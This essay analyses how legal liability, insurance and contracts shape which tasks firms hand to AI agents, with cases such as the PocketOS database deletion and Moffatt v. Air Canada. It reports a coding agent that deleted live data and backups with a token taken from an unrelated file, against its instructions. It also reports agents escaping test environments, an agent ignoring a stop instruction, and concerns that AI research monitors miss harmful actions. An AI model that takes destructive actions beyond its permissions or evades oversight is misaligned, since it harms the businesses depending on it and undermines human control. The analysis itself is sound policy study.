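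The sample dates from late 2025 and early 2026, and people may check less of the work now. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company reports that by August its interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

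### Which explanation fits best

High wages alone do not predict where people use AI. Managers are well paid and hold 7% of American jobs, but management tasks account for only 4% of Claude sessions. Conversations about better-paid work tend to use more computing power, but pharmacists are an exception. They earn $68 an hour, nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about their tasks involve only about a twentieth as much text. Liability might be keeping AI away from the harder parts of a pharmacist's job, or people might just be asking short questions about medicines.

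Appel and colleagues found that businesses using the API were not very sensitive to price. The tasks businesses most often gave Claude tended to cost more than the rarer ones. The researchers concluded that a model's abilities and the value of automating a task seem to matter more than the cost of running the model. This supports the explanations based on difficulty and savings, but the researchers did not measure liability.

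Business intelligence accounts for no more than a few per cent of the agent actions, even though an internal sales report exposes a firm to no more liability than internal code does, and usually less. Light liability may have removed an obstacle to coding agents, but something else must explain why agents spread so much further in coding than in other low-liability work.

Liability also doesn't easily explain differences in supervision. New users of Claude Code let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%, even though experience doesn't change who would pay for a mistake. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Many have therefore replaced advance approval with watching the agent and stepping in. Part of the difference may arise because people who distrust the agent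 stop using it before reaching 750 sessions.

Blog posts provide a similar comparison outside programming. The median chat that produces a post or article has 13 rounds of conversation, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human instruction. A false statement about somebody would be equally defamatory in either case, so the product's design and the habits of the people who choose it evidently affect how much they delegate.

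Anthropic also found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler or searching for unknown security flaws. If firms supervised agents according to what a failure could cost them, complex tasks would probably get at least as much attention as simple ones. The effort of checking better explains the gap, because approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds.

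One comparison does support the idea that liability affects which tasks are automated first. Claude rated each action's autonomy from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the ratings for groups of similar actions. Cryptocurrency trading scored 7.7, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2. Looking up a record is much easier than trading at a profit, but showing it to the wrong person can lead to a privacy claim, whereas people who lose their own money trading usually have nobody to sue. However, the autonomy score is low whenever an agent follows an explicit request, and most record searches begin with one. Some of the trades may also have been simulations.

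Easy testing and valuable output therefore explain coding's lead better than light liability does. The low use of agents in medicine and law is harder to interpret, because mistakes there are both expensive and difficult to spot.

### Similar tasks with different exposure

The table pairs tasks that need similar skills but carry different liability exposure.

| Lower exposure | Higher exposure | What else differs |
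|---|---|---|
| Drafting code for a firm's own use | Drafting and filing a court document | Tests catch many coding errors; a lawyer usually has to sign the filing |
| Summarising a contract for a colleague | Advising a client whether to sign it | Advice depends on the client's aims; many places reserve it for lawyers |
| Answering an insurance customer's call | Selling that customer a policy | The sale requires a licensed person |

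A model that writes good code can probably also write a fluent legal brief, but the person who files the brief is responsible for its contents. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Such errors are also harder to catch in a brief than in code, because a program that calls a nonexistent function normally fails when it runs, while a nonexistent case goes unnoticed until someone looks it up. If firms automate coding and keep lawyers on court filings, they may do so as much because briefs are harder to check as because lawyers can be fined.

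Summarizing a contract for a colleague and advising a client on whether to sign it make a closer comparison, because the model reads the same document for both tasks. A colleague who gets a bad summary can still check the contract, while a client who gets bad advice may sign it and lose money. But advising is also harder, because good advice requires knowing what the client wants and can afford.

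Insurance calls come closest to holding difficulty constant. The AI company Liberate runs agents that handle over 3.5 million voice transactions a month for more than 70 insurers and brokers. Its chief executive, Amrish Singh, says a licensed human still signs (Hinton, 2026, *When Your AI Calls The Insurer's AI, Who Owns The Mistake?*). Software that can discuss a policy with a customer could surely record the customer's acceptance, so technical difficulty is a poor explanation for the human signature. But licensing alone is enough to explain it, and the signature might remain even if the developer offered to pay for every mistake.

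Such pairs can show that firms add human sign-off where a legal commitment begins, even though the work hardly changes, but not whether the cause is liability, licensing, professional habit or concern for the client. A better test would be a software company that uses an agent to maintain a customer's program under a contract capping damages at a year's fees, then agrees to a cap ten times higher while the program stays the same. If the company starts reviewing the agent's changes for that customer alone, liability is probably the reason. But if the customer asked for the higher cap because it had started using the program for something more dangerous, the company might be responding to the danger instead.

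### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. A coding agent deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. PocketOS was using Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the sequence of events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

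The agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it ran into mismatched login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access token, a kind of password for software, from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but Railway's tokens also gave permission to delete live data. A single command erased the volume in nine seconds, along with its backups, which Railway stored in the same volume. PocketOS's newest remaining backup was three months old.

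When Crane asked why this had happened, the model generated a message saying it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's explanation of its own behaviour isn't reliable evidence of its cause. However, the agent's instructions did warn against destructive commands nobody had requested, and Railway's system carried out the command without prompting for confirmation.

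The next morning, people arrived to pick up cars from rental businesses that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails, and expected billing problems to take weeks to fix. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway later recovered the data, so the permanent loss was much smaller than it first appeared. By then, the disruption had already harmed PocketOS and its customers.

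The loss fell on them first because they depended on the data, and several facts would make it hard to pass on. The harm was financial, PocketOS had stored the token where the agent could reach it, and Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume also deletes its backups. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that API deletion was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. A supplier can use such warnings to argue that its product worked as described.

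PocketOS could point out that Cursor's documentation described guardrails that could stop an agent from destroying live systems. According to Crane, a Cursor staff member acknowledged in December 2025 that one of the company's restrictions had a critical bug, after an agent ignored an instruction to stop. The Autopilot verdict against Tesla suggests that a company may be easier to sue if it keeps promoting a safeguard it knows has failed. Crane also blamed Railway for giving every token such broad powers, and said that PocketOS had contacted lawyers.

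Railway could have prevented most of the harm cheaply. Its website already gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but deletions through its API took effect immediately. Railway extended the delay to the API within days of the incident. It had known about the danger before then, but the prospect of paying damages had not led it to make the change. Bad publicity or the wish to keep customers seems to have been more effective.

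The deletion also weakens the argument that software mistakes are easy to reverse. Programmers can restore an old version of their code, but that doesn't bring back live data the code has erased. Anthropic's 0.8% figure might not include actions like this one, because deleting a test volume with backups would look recoverable to anyone who didn't know where the volume and backups really were.

### A chatbot's promise to a passenger

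Customers can recover a loss more easily when a company's software directly gives them false information. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline had to pay for its chatbot's mistake.

Jake Moffatt used Air Canada's chatbot in November 2022 while booking a flight after a grandmother's death. It stated that passengers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of a ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards, but the airline refused because its actual policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had included a link to a page explaining that policy.

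British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ruled for Moffatt in February 2024. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that passengers had no reason to trust one part of its website more than another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

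Moffatt's loss was purely financial, but it fell within the exception for defendants who take on responsibility towards the claimant. The tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information and didn't act as an agent. Still, a company whose agent booked the wrong flight would find the tribunal's reasoning hard to escape. Some staff still try a similar argument. Hinton describes an airline representative who refused responsibility for a mistaken rebooking email because "AI sends those emails". Singh responded that the AI was working on the airline's behalf.

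An award of this size gives companies little reason to return to human staff. Suppose a chatbot saves C$5.50 on each conversation. It would still save money overall if fewer than about one conversation in 150 led to an award like Moffatt's. If handling each claim cost a further C$2,000, the threshold would be about one in 500. Human staff also give wrong answers, which makes the chatbot more attractive. Liability would matter more if the same false statement misled thousands of customers and they all claimed.

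### Insurance and contracts for agents

The PocketOS deletion would fit awkwardly under a cyber insurance policy, because nobody hacked the company. Most such policies are written for security events, such as an employee stealing data or an attacker taking down a server. Insurers were already reviewing this wording by late August 2026, when Reuters interviewed eight industry executives for a report that Claims Journal republished as *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked companies' computers, without any reported damage.

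Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the AI insurer Armilla, told Reuters that the harder cases have no conventional attacker and perhaps no unauthorised use of a password. For example, a company might give an agent access to its network to repair security flaws, and the agent might exploit one of them and expose private data. The company would have suffered a data breach even though the agent had permission to access the network.

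Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their existing wording, unlike the general liability insurers that have filed broad AI exclusions. QBE treats AI as worsening familiar cyber risks, and still covers losses when an AI failure leads to a conventional cyber incident. Beazley says it is developing new cover. Some insurers are discussing narrower exclusions, including one for a failure in a widely used model that affects many customers at once. They are also debating whether an agent that works as designed but makes an expensive decision has caused a cyber loss.

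It is often unclear which insurance policy would pay for a loss caused by AI. The insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM have named four kinds of AI loss, including a data breach and a faulty output that harms another business. According to *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026), their report says that each kind involves different policies but doesn't match losses to policies. A firm deciding whether to let an agent work unchecked may therefore have to treat the loss as uninsured, which gives it some reason to keep human sign-off. That reason would disappear if insurers made clear which policy pays and charged the same premium whether or not anyone checked the work. Cyber insurers could instead require restricted permissions and separate backups, which would have helped PocketOS more than having a person approve every edit.

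There is little sign that contracts are moving the risk to developers. Mack (2026), in *Contracts Covering Risk As Insurance Retreats from AI Exposure*, wrote in March that suppliers' promises to cover customers' losses had shrunk as insurers withdrew. The law firm Honigman says AI suppliers' contracts heavily favour the supplier, and questions what a supplier's promise to cover losses is worth without adequate insurance behind it. In December, Sweeney (2026), in *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, complained that software companies still pass the risk to the customer. These are lawyers' and commentators' impressions rather than a count of contracts, and large customers may negotiate better terms in private. The EU's new product liability rules won't shift this risk to developers either, because they don't cover business losses like those at PocketOS.

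## Checking whether the tasks automated first are the least harmful

If firms first automate the tasks where they expect to pay the least in liability, the order is safe only if those tasks also cause the least harm when they go wrong. The deletion at PocketOS disrupted rental businesses that were unlikely to be compensated, so low liability exposure doesn't guarantee low social harm. An analyst can look for such mismatches by scoring each task's liability exposure and potential harm separately.

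### The two-by-two test

| | Failures do little harm | Failures do great harm |
|---|---|---|
| High liability exposure | Making adverts that might copy someone's photograph | Driving a taxi; reading scans |
| Low liability exposure | Drafting an internal sales report | Changing software that thousands of businesses use; AI research |

Sales reports, shared software and AI research will all be automated before scan reading if liability sets the order. Automating sales reports early is not a concern, but automating shared software and AI research early is dangerous, because the firm has little financial reason to wait until the machine is reliable.

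Evaluators should score harm before asking who could sue, because a failure that never leads to a lawsuit is easily mistaken for a harmless one. The score should cover a year's use rather than a single mistake. If one chatbot conversation in ten million contributed to a serious injury, a service with a billion conversations a day would contribute to 100 serious injuries daily.

A high harm score alone isn't a reason to keep people on a task. Driving is dangerous, but Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do. The order is unsafe when firms automate a high-harm task while the machine still causes more harm than the person it replaces.

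A task can do a lot of harm but carry little liability exposure for four reasons. One is that the harm is spread across many people. A billing system that overcharges a million customers by $5 each costs them $5 million in total, but no one would hire a lawyer to recover $5. American customers could sometimes sue as a group, though many contracts make them give up that right. Investors who bought shares at prices distorted by Knight Capital's faulty software were in a similar position.

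Harm can also be impossible to trace. Suppose an AI system leaves a weakness in a program, and thieves exploit it two years later to steal medical records. The patients may learn of the theft but never find out which change let the thieves in.

In other cases, victims know whom to sue but the harm is larger than the firm can pay. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, argue for separating injurers who can't be caught from those who can't pay, because the two problems, which economists had often treated as the same, need different remedies. If victims identify the responsible firm one time in four, quadrupling the damages restores the full expected payment, but it has no effect on a firm that would already lose everything it owns.

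Finally, the law may grant immunity, as it does to American internet platforms for most of what their users post. Military uses largely escape tort law because people can sue a government only where it has consented. The United States does not consent to suits over wartime combat, and it often shields its contractors too.

### When the harm is more than the firm owns

The economist Steven Shavell set out the standard analysis of firms that can't pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, considers someone who can spend $x$ on care to reduce the probability $p(x)$ of an accident that does harm $L$. Society is best off when

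$$x + p(x)L$$

is as small as possible. But an injurer who owns only $y$, and $y$ is less than $L$, can't lose more than $y$. Under strict liability, an injurer who cares only about average costs therefore minimises

$$x + p(x)y.$$

Because $y$ is smaller than $L$, the injurer spends too little on care, and may spend nothing if $y$ is small enough.

In this invented example, a developer has $1 billion in assets and expects to earn $200 million from an AI system that could cause a $50 billion accident. A $100 million safeguard would halve the risk.

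| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident | 1% | 0.5% |
| Expected harm | $500 million | $250 million |
| Damages the developer expects to pay | $10 million | $5 million |
| Developer's total cost | $10 million | $105 million |
| Society's total cost | $500 million | $350 million |

The safeguard would save society $150 million but leave the developer $95 million worse off, so the developer leaves it out. Even with the safeguard, the system would cost society more than the $200 million it earns, so the developer shouldn't run it. The developer runs it anyway and expects to keep $190 million of the earnings.

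It won't want insurance either, because full cover without the safeguard would cost at least $500 million, and 98% of that would pay for losses that victims would otherwise bear.

Shavell found that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, because a careful injurer then owes nothing. If courts treated the safeguard as reasonable care, a developer would need to own $10 billion for the safeguard to be worth buying. Under strict liability, it would need $20 billion, because the safeguard would only halve its expected payment. However, a developer that met the negligence standard would pay nothing for the remaining risk, and would still run a system that society would be better off without.

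The largest AI developers have assets worth far more than $1 billion, so the threat of damages can deter them from risking quite large accidents. It does less to deter a start-up that builds on the same models.

### Punishing small accidents for the risk of large ones

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a way to make developers take account of disasters they could never pay for. In Noema, Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people. Any award of damages would bankrupt the company responsible, so it would have no further financial reason to care whether the death toll could be higher.

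Weil wants courts to award punitive damages earlier, when a related but smaller accident occurs. Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster that its developer couldn't pay for. The expected harm is $100 million. The system also has a 1 in 20 chance of causing a $10 million accident that the developer could pay for. Adding $2 billion in punitive damages for the smaller accident would raise the developer's expected costs by $100 million, about as much as if it had to pay for the disaster.

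In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil identifies two obstacles in current law: victims must prove negligence, and punitive damages are available only in limited circumstances. Weil would replace negligence with strict liability and make punitive damages easier to award. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil also suggests requiring insurance for training and deploying advanced systems, and sending part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) describes a more recent version, in which the insurance requirement grows with a model's dangerous capabilities.

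The scheme depends on somebody suffering a smaller injury first. If the smaller accident had only a 1 in 10,000 chance, punitive damages would have to be $1 trillion to have the same effect, and the developer couldn't pay that either. Weil suggests announcing the new rules before the first case arises, so that companies take them into account early. This would help with smaller accidents that are reasonably likely, but not with a disaster that comes without warning.

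Companies might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. In the example, a developer that spent $20 million on eliminating the $10 million accident would save $100 million in expected punitive damages, while the chance of disaster stayed at 1 in 1,000. The public would also lose the warning that the small accidents provide. Weil accepts this objection in a reply under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, but says the punitive damages should depend heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated. That makes sense in principle, but a jury would have to estimate how much a precaution against one kind of accident reduces the chance of another that has never happened.

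The US Constitution is also an obstacle. The $2 billion award is 200 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. Weil's approach could still succeed, because the Court had upheld a much higher ratio in 1993, partly because the defendant's conduct could have caused a far larger loss.

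Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve safety when insurers can see how careful their customers are, and to weaken the incentive for care when they can't. If an insurer could verify the $100 million safeguard in the first example, it could cut the premium from $500 million to $250 million, and a developer with a profitable enough system would install it. If the insurer couldn't verify the safeguard, it would charge the same premium either way, so the developer wouldn't install it. With AI, insurers have few past losses to learn from, and many are trying to exclude the risk altogether.

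Some scholars therefore think regulation suits catastrophic risk better. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law mainly as a way to fill the gap until proper regulation exists. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the central problem, that developers impose risks on others. A regulator can demand precautions before anyone is hurt, whether or not the developer could pay afterwards. But as Shavell pointed out in 1986, the regulator has to know which precautions to demand, and a firm that complies still doesn't pay for the remaining risk. Shavell thought a combination of policies would probably work best.

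The case for regulation seems stronger for a disaster with no smaller accidents before it. Punitive damages are more promising for risks that produce frequent minor failures of the same kind, such as agents that damage other companies' systems.

### AI research inside AI companies

AI companies are handing more of their own research to AI. This may be the most important task with low liability exposure and high potential harm. A failed experiment mostly wastes the company's own computing time, and no outside customer has bought the result. If a mistake by an AI doing this research made a later model dangerous, a victim would struggle to trace the injury back through months of training, and the damage might exceed what the company could pay. The company still has some exposure, because outsiders could sue if research agents broke into their computers.

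Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Claude writes over 90% of the company's code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that in August 2026 Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from 1% in March, and worked with people on more than 90% of it.

Anthropic says that Claude isn't fully autonomous in any part of the work it measured, so the projects as a whole are still assisted, but many of the individual steps are automated. About 30,000 agents were working on the main internal platform at any one time, and Anthropic's system made more than a billion decisions that month about whether to let their actions proceed. A person spending one second on each decision would need over 30 years. Software must therefore do most of the screening, and most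 actions take effect before anyone looks at them.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week study by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. On well-defined tasks, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. This estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year.

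Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more productive researchers must have become:

1. Models improve through better methods and more computing power. If the growth of computing power hasn't sped up, better methods have to supply all the extra progress, so they must be arriving perhaps two to three times as fast.
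2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, doubling the rate of discovery with the same computing power takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.
3. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten.

Supervision would be harder if researchers produced ten times as much and spent the same number of hours checking it, because each piece of work would get a tenth of the attention. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

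A fault in one model could pass to its successors faster than people can find it. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's warning that rare cases of misalignment (behaviour that developers did not intend) might compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that fully automated AI research arriving this quickly would probably kill everyone. No company could compensate anyone for that, so the threat of damages adds almost nothing to a developer's existing reasons to avoid it.

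Google DeepMind was more cautious in October. It had seen no significant acceleration in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI could be contributing a great deal without speeding up overall progress if gains from other sources have become harder to make. Kavukcuoglu may also have had a commercial reason to sound more enthusiastic than the October report.

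There is a reasonable case that AI research is fairly safe to automate early. Anthropic can rerun a bad experiment or discard a bad model before anyone outside the company uses it. Its staff know the technology better than almost any customer would, and it screens every action before it takes effect. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low.

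That agreement deserves weight because METR saw a private version of the risk report. But METR also thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the same risks, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey.

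One screening decision in 47,000 blocked an action, which amounts to at least 21,000 blocked actions in the month, but nobody outside the company can tell from these figures how many harmful actions got through. Discarding a model doesn't undo everything it did. If it wrote flawed training data for its successor, the flaw may survive in the successor after the company deletes the original.

Outsiders have little independent evidence on any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes public evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. An insurer setting a premium would have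 the same difficulty. If 11 weeks of privileged access left METR with a range of 1.1 to 2.9, an ordinary insurance questionnaire wouldn't reveal much.

None of this shows that low liability is why AI research was automated early. Much of the work is coding, which is easy to test, and a faster lab gains an advantage over its rivals. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses an unreleased Anthropic model that scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. A company worried about lawsuits might keep a stronger model for internal use, but Mowshowitz suggests other plausible reasons, including that the model was too specialised to sell, was too dangerous to release or might help competitors. Low exposure still matters because it removes a check that would apply if a hospital used the same model.

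### Chatbots that reached the public before the lawsuits

Advice chatbots show that a task can appear to carry little liability until long after it is in mass use. Therapists and doctors need a licence to advise patients and usually carry malpractice insurance. ChatGPT began answering the same kinds of questions in 2022, with no professional checking each answer. Any injuries were scattered among a huge number of conversations, and it was hard to prove that a chatbot had caused one.

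Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the eight accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

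The allegations don't show how much harm the chatbots did. Among so many users, some would have harmed themselves without a chatbot, and others may have got help they couldn't otherwise afford. A court has to decide whether the product caused a particular injury, but an analyst comparing tasks needs to know whether users as a group were better or worse off than they would have been without the chatbots.

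State lawsuits partly solve the problem of thinly spread harm, because an attorney general can sue over many people's experiences at once, even if no victim has found a lawyer. But the suits came more than three years after the product's launch. An analyst who estimated liability exposure in 2023 from the number of court judgments would have put it near zero, yet OpenAI may now face a large bill for past conversations.

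### Where liability does hold back dangerous tasks

Defenders of liability argue that it usually produces the right order because the worst injuries lead to the largest claims. Their argument is most plausible for physical injuries with an obvious cause. When a car kills someone, the family knows whose car it was, and a lawyer may take the case for a share of the damages. The Autopilot verdict against Tesla gave other carmakers a strong reason to supervise drivers carefully. Medical device makers also seem to have introduced safer products during and after mass lawsuits.

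Waymo fits this view too, although it automated a dangerous task early. A company that expects to pay for its crashes has a reason to make its cars safe before expanding, and Waymo's injury record is good. But liability can also delay beneficial medical tools, such as software that reads scans with fewer mistakes than doctors make.

Regulators also restrict driverless cars and unsupervised diagnosis, so liability is not the only reason for caution in those fields. Chatbots better show the effect of liability alone, because no regulator had to approve ChatGPT before people began asking it for medical advice. The threat of lawsuits did not keep it off the market, but defenders of liability could reply that software companies had rarely paid for such harm, so OpenAI had little reason to expect lawsuits in 2022. The current suits allow a fairer test. If OpenAI now restricts conversations about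 medicine and self-harm more than conversations about equally difficult subjects that nobody has sued over, liability may be having the effect its defenders expect, though bad publicity could produce the same change.

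## Checking whether early automation teaches what riskier tasks need

Starting with tasks that carry little liability could still be good policy if early failures taught people how to automate riskier tasks safely. But people don't automatically learn from these failures. PocketOS lost its data eleven days after another Railway customer had the same kind of deletion.

### Four conditions for safety learning

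A failure in one task makes another task safer only if:

1. somebody notices it;
2. somebody traces it to a cause;
3. people outside the firm hear about it;
4. it resembles failures that could happen in the next task.

A failure yields a useful lesson only if people notice it, trace its cause, and report it, and the report is relevant to the next task. For example, if people notice 600 of 1,000 failures, trace 300, and report 30, and a third of those reports are relevant, the 1,000 failures yield ten useful lessons. Automating twice as much would yield 20 lessons but cause twice the harm, while reporting 60 of the 300 traced failures instead of 30 would yield 20 lessons with no extra harm.

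The ratings below are rough judgments about four tasks that AI took on early and that seemed to carry little liability at the time.

| Task | Noticed? | Traced? | Reported to others? | Similar to riskier work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Often within minutes, but security flaws can stay hidden for years | Often, because version records show each change | Rarely, unless customers suffer | Partly |
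| Internal sales reports | Often not, because a wrong figure looks like a right one | Rarely | Almost never | Slightly |
| Chatbot advice | Sudden harm sometimes, slow harm rarely | Usually disputed | By families, journalists and lawyers | Very, for medical advice |
| AI research | Uncertain | With difficulty, after months of training | When the company chooses | Very, because faults can pass to later models |

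Coding best meets the first two conditions. But a firm that repairs its own billing program has little reason to tell anyone, so most of what it learns stays inside the firm. Firms can safely automate sales reports early, but they learn very little from doing so, because hardly anyone investigates a mistake that did no damage.

Public records capture only a small part of AI incidents. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The paper calls these figures severe underestimates because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents and reporting laws set high thresholds. An editor at the AI Incident Database also says the database records a fraction of the incidents that occur.

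The missing failures also differ from the recorded ones. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, explains that sudden, alarming events that can end up in court are more likely to be recorded. When a child slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot, there is rarely an event that anyone would report. In MIT's incident tracker, only 2% of incidents happened before the system was in use, so it includes almost none of the failures that developers catch in testing, where lessons can be learned with the least harm. People caused about half of the incidents on purpose, often by making deepfake videos, and these deliberate incidents are little help in understanding how a well-meant system fails.

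Even an obvious harm is difficult to trace to its cause. The International AI Safety Report, quoted by the law firm Hogan Lovells, finds that harms "can be difficult to trace to specific design choices". One reason is that developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility. Airmic, an association of risk managers, highlights the report's warning that it can be hard to tell when and how an agent failed. At PocketOS, people quickly found the command that deleted the data and the token whose excessive permissions allowed it. They could fix the token, but nobody established why the model issued the command.

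### Whether to wait or to learn by using

Economists have modelled how fast society should adopt a technology whose harms are uncertain. Their advice depends heavily on where they assume information about those harms comes from.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, favour waiting. In their model, each industry chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster but might lead to a disaster. If $\mu$ is the probability that a disaster is coming and $\lambda$ is the rate at which it would arrive, then every quiet year makes people more optimistic:

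$$\dot\mu = -\lambda\mu(1-\mu).$$

With a starting probability of 20% and an average wait of 20 years for a disaster that is coming, 20 quiet years would reduce the probability to about 8%. Society should move an industry to the new technology when

$$\alpha Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(\delta-\alpha)Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right].$$

The left side is the extra output from switching now, where $Q_N$ and $Q_O$ measure the quality of the new and old technologies and $\alpha$ is how well the new one suits the industry. The right side is the expected loss, which is the chance $\mu\lambda$ that disaster strikes, times the chance $\eta$ that the industry can't switch back, times the value of what it would then lose. That value is the old technology's future output plus the amount by which the damage $\delta$ exceeds the new technology's output. The technologies improve at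 rates $g_O$ and $g_N$, and $\rho$ is the rate at which society discounts the future.

Industries with the smallest potential damage should therefore switch first. In a numerical example, damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output and half the industries can't switch back. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, the best path takes about 40 years to reach every industry. At 3.8%, it takes almost 60 years, because the damage grows with the technology's abilities. With a discount rate of 4%, the faster growth makes $\rho-g_N$ seven times smaller and the last term of the formula seven times larger. For industries with small potential damage, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

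Firms use the same formula but replace $\delta$ with $\gamma$, the part of the damage they expect to bear. They adopt too early, and if the industries with the highest social damage have the lowest private damage, they also adopt in the wrong order. Suppose a disaster in shared software would cost society five times the industry's output but cost its firms only one times output, while in scan reading the social and private damage would each be twice output. Firms would automate the shared software first, although automating scan reading first would be better for society. A uniform tax on AI would delay adoption in both industries without changing the order. Acemoglu and Lensman show that taxes tailored to each industry could reverse it. A regulatory sandbox, which in their model bars the most dangerous industries from using the technology until a set date, could do the same. Both policies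 require regulators to have some idea which industries are dangerous.

In this model, society learns as time passes, however little it uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that harm shows up only in use. His model has two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit $b$ in each period and, with probability $\mu$, does damage $d$ that exceeds the benefit. If society adopts fully in the first period, it learns whether the technology is harmful and can drop it before the second. With future benefits discounted by a factor $\beta$, adoption is worth

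$$b-\mu d+\beta(1-\mu)b.$$

Take $b=1$, $d=4$, $\beta=0.9$ and a 30% chance of harm. Society expects to lose 0.2 in the first period but to gain 0.63 in the second, so adopting at once is worth 0.43 even though the technology looks like a bad bet today. Without learning, society should adopt only if the chance of harm is below 25%. With learning, the limit rises to about 39%. (Gans's draft prints a higher limit because of a sign error in its formula.)

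Gans also works out how the advice changes if adoption is permanent:

| How society learns | Adoption can be undone | Adoption is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Adopt faster | Optimists should slow down; moderate pessimists should start sooner |
| Through laboratory tests or the passing of time | No change | Optimists should slow down; pessimists needn't change |

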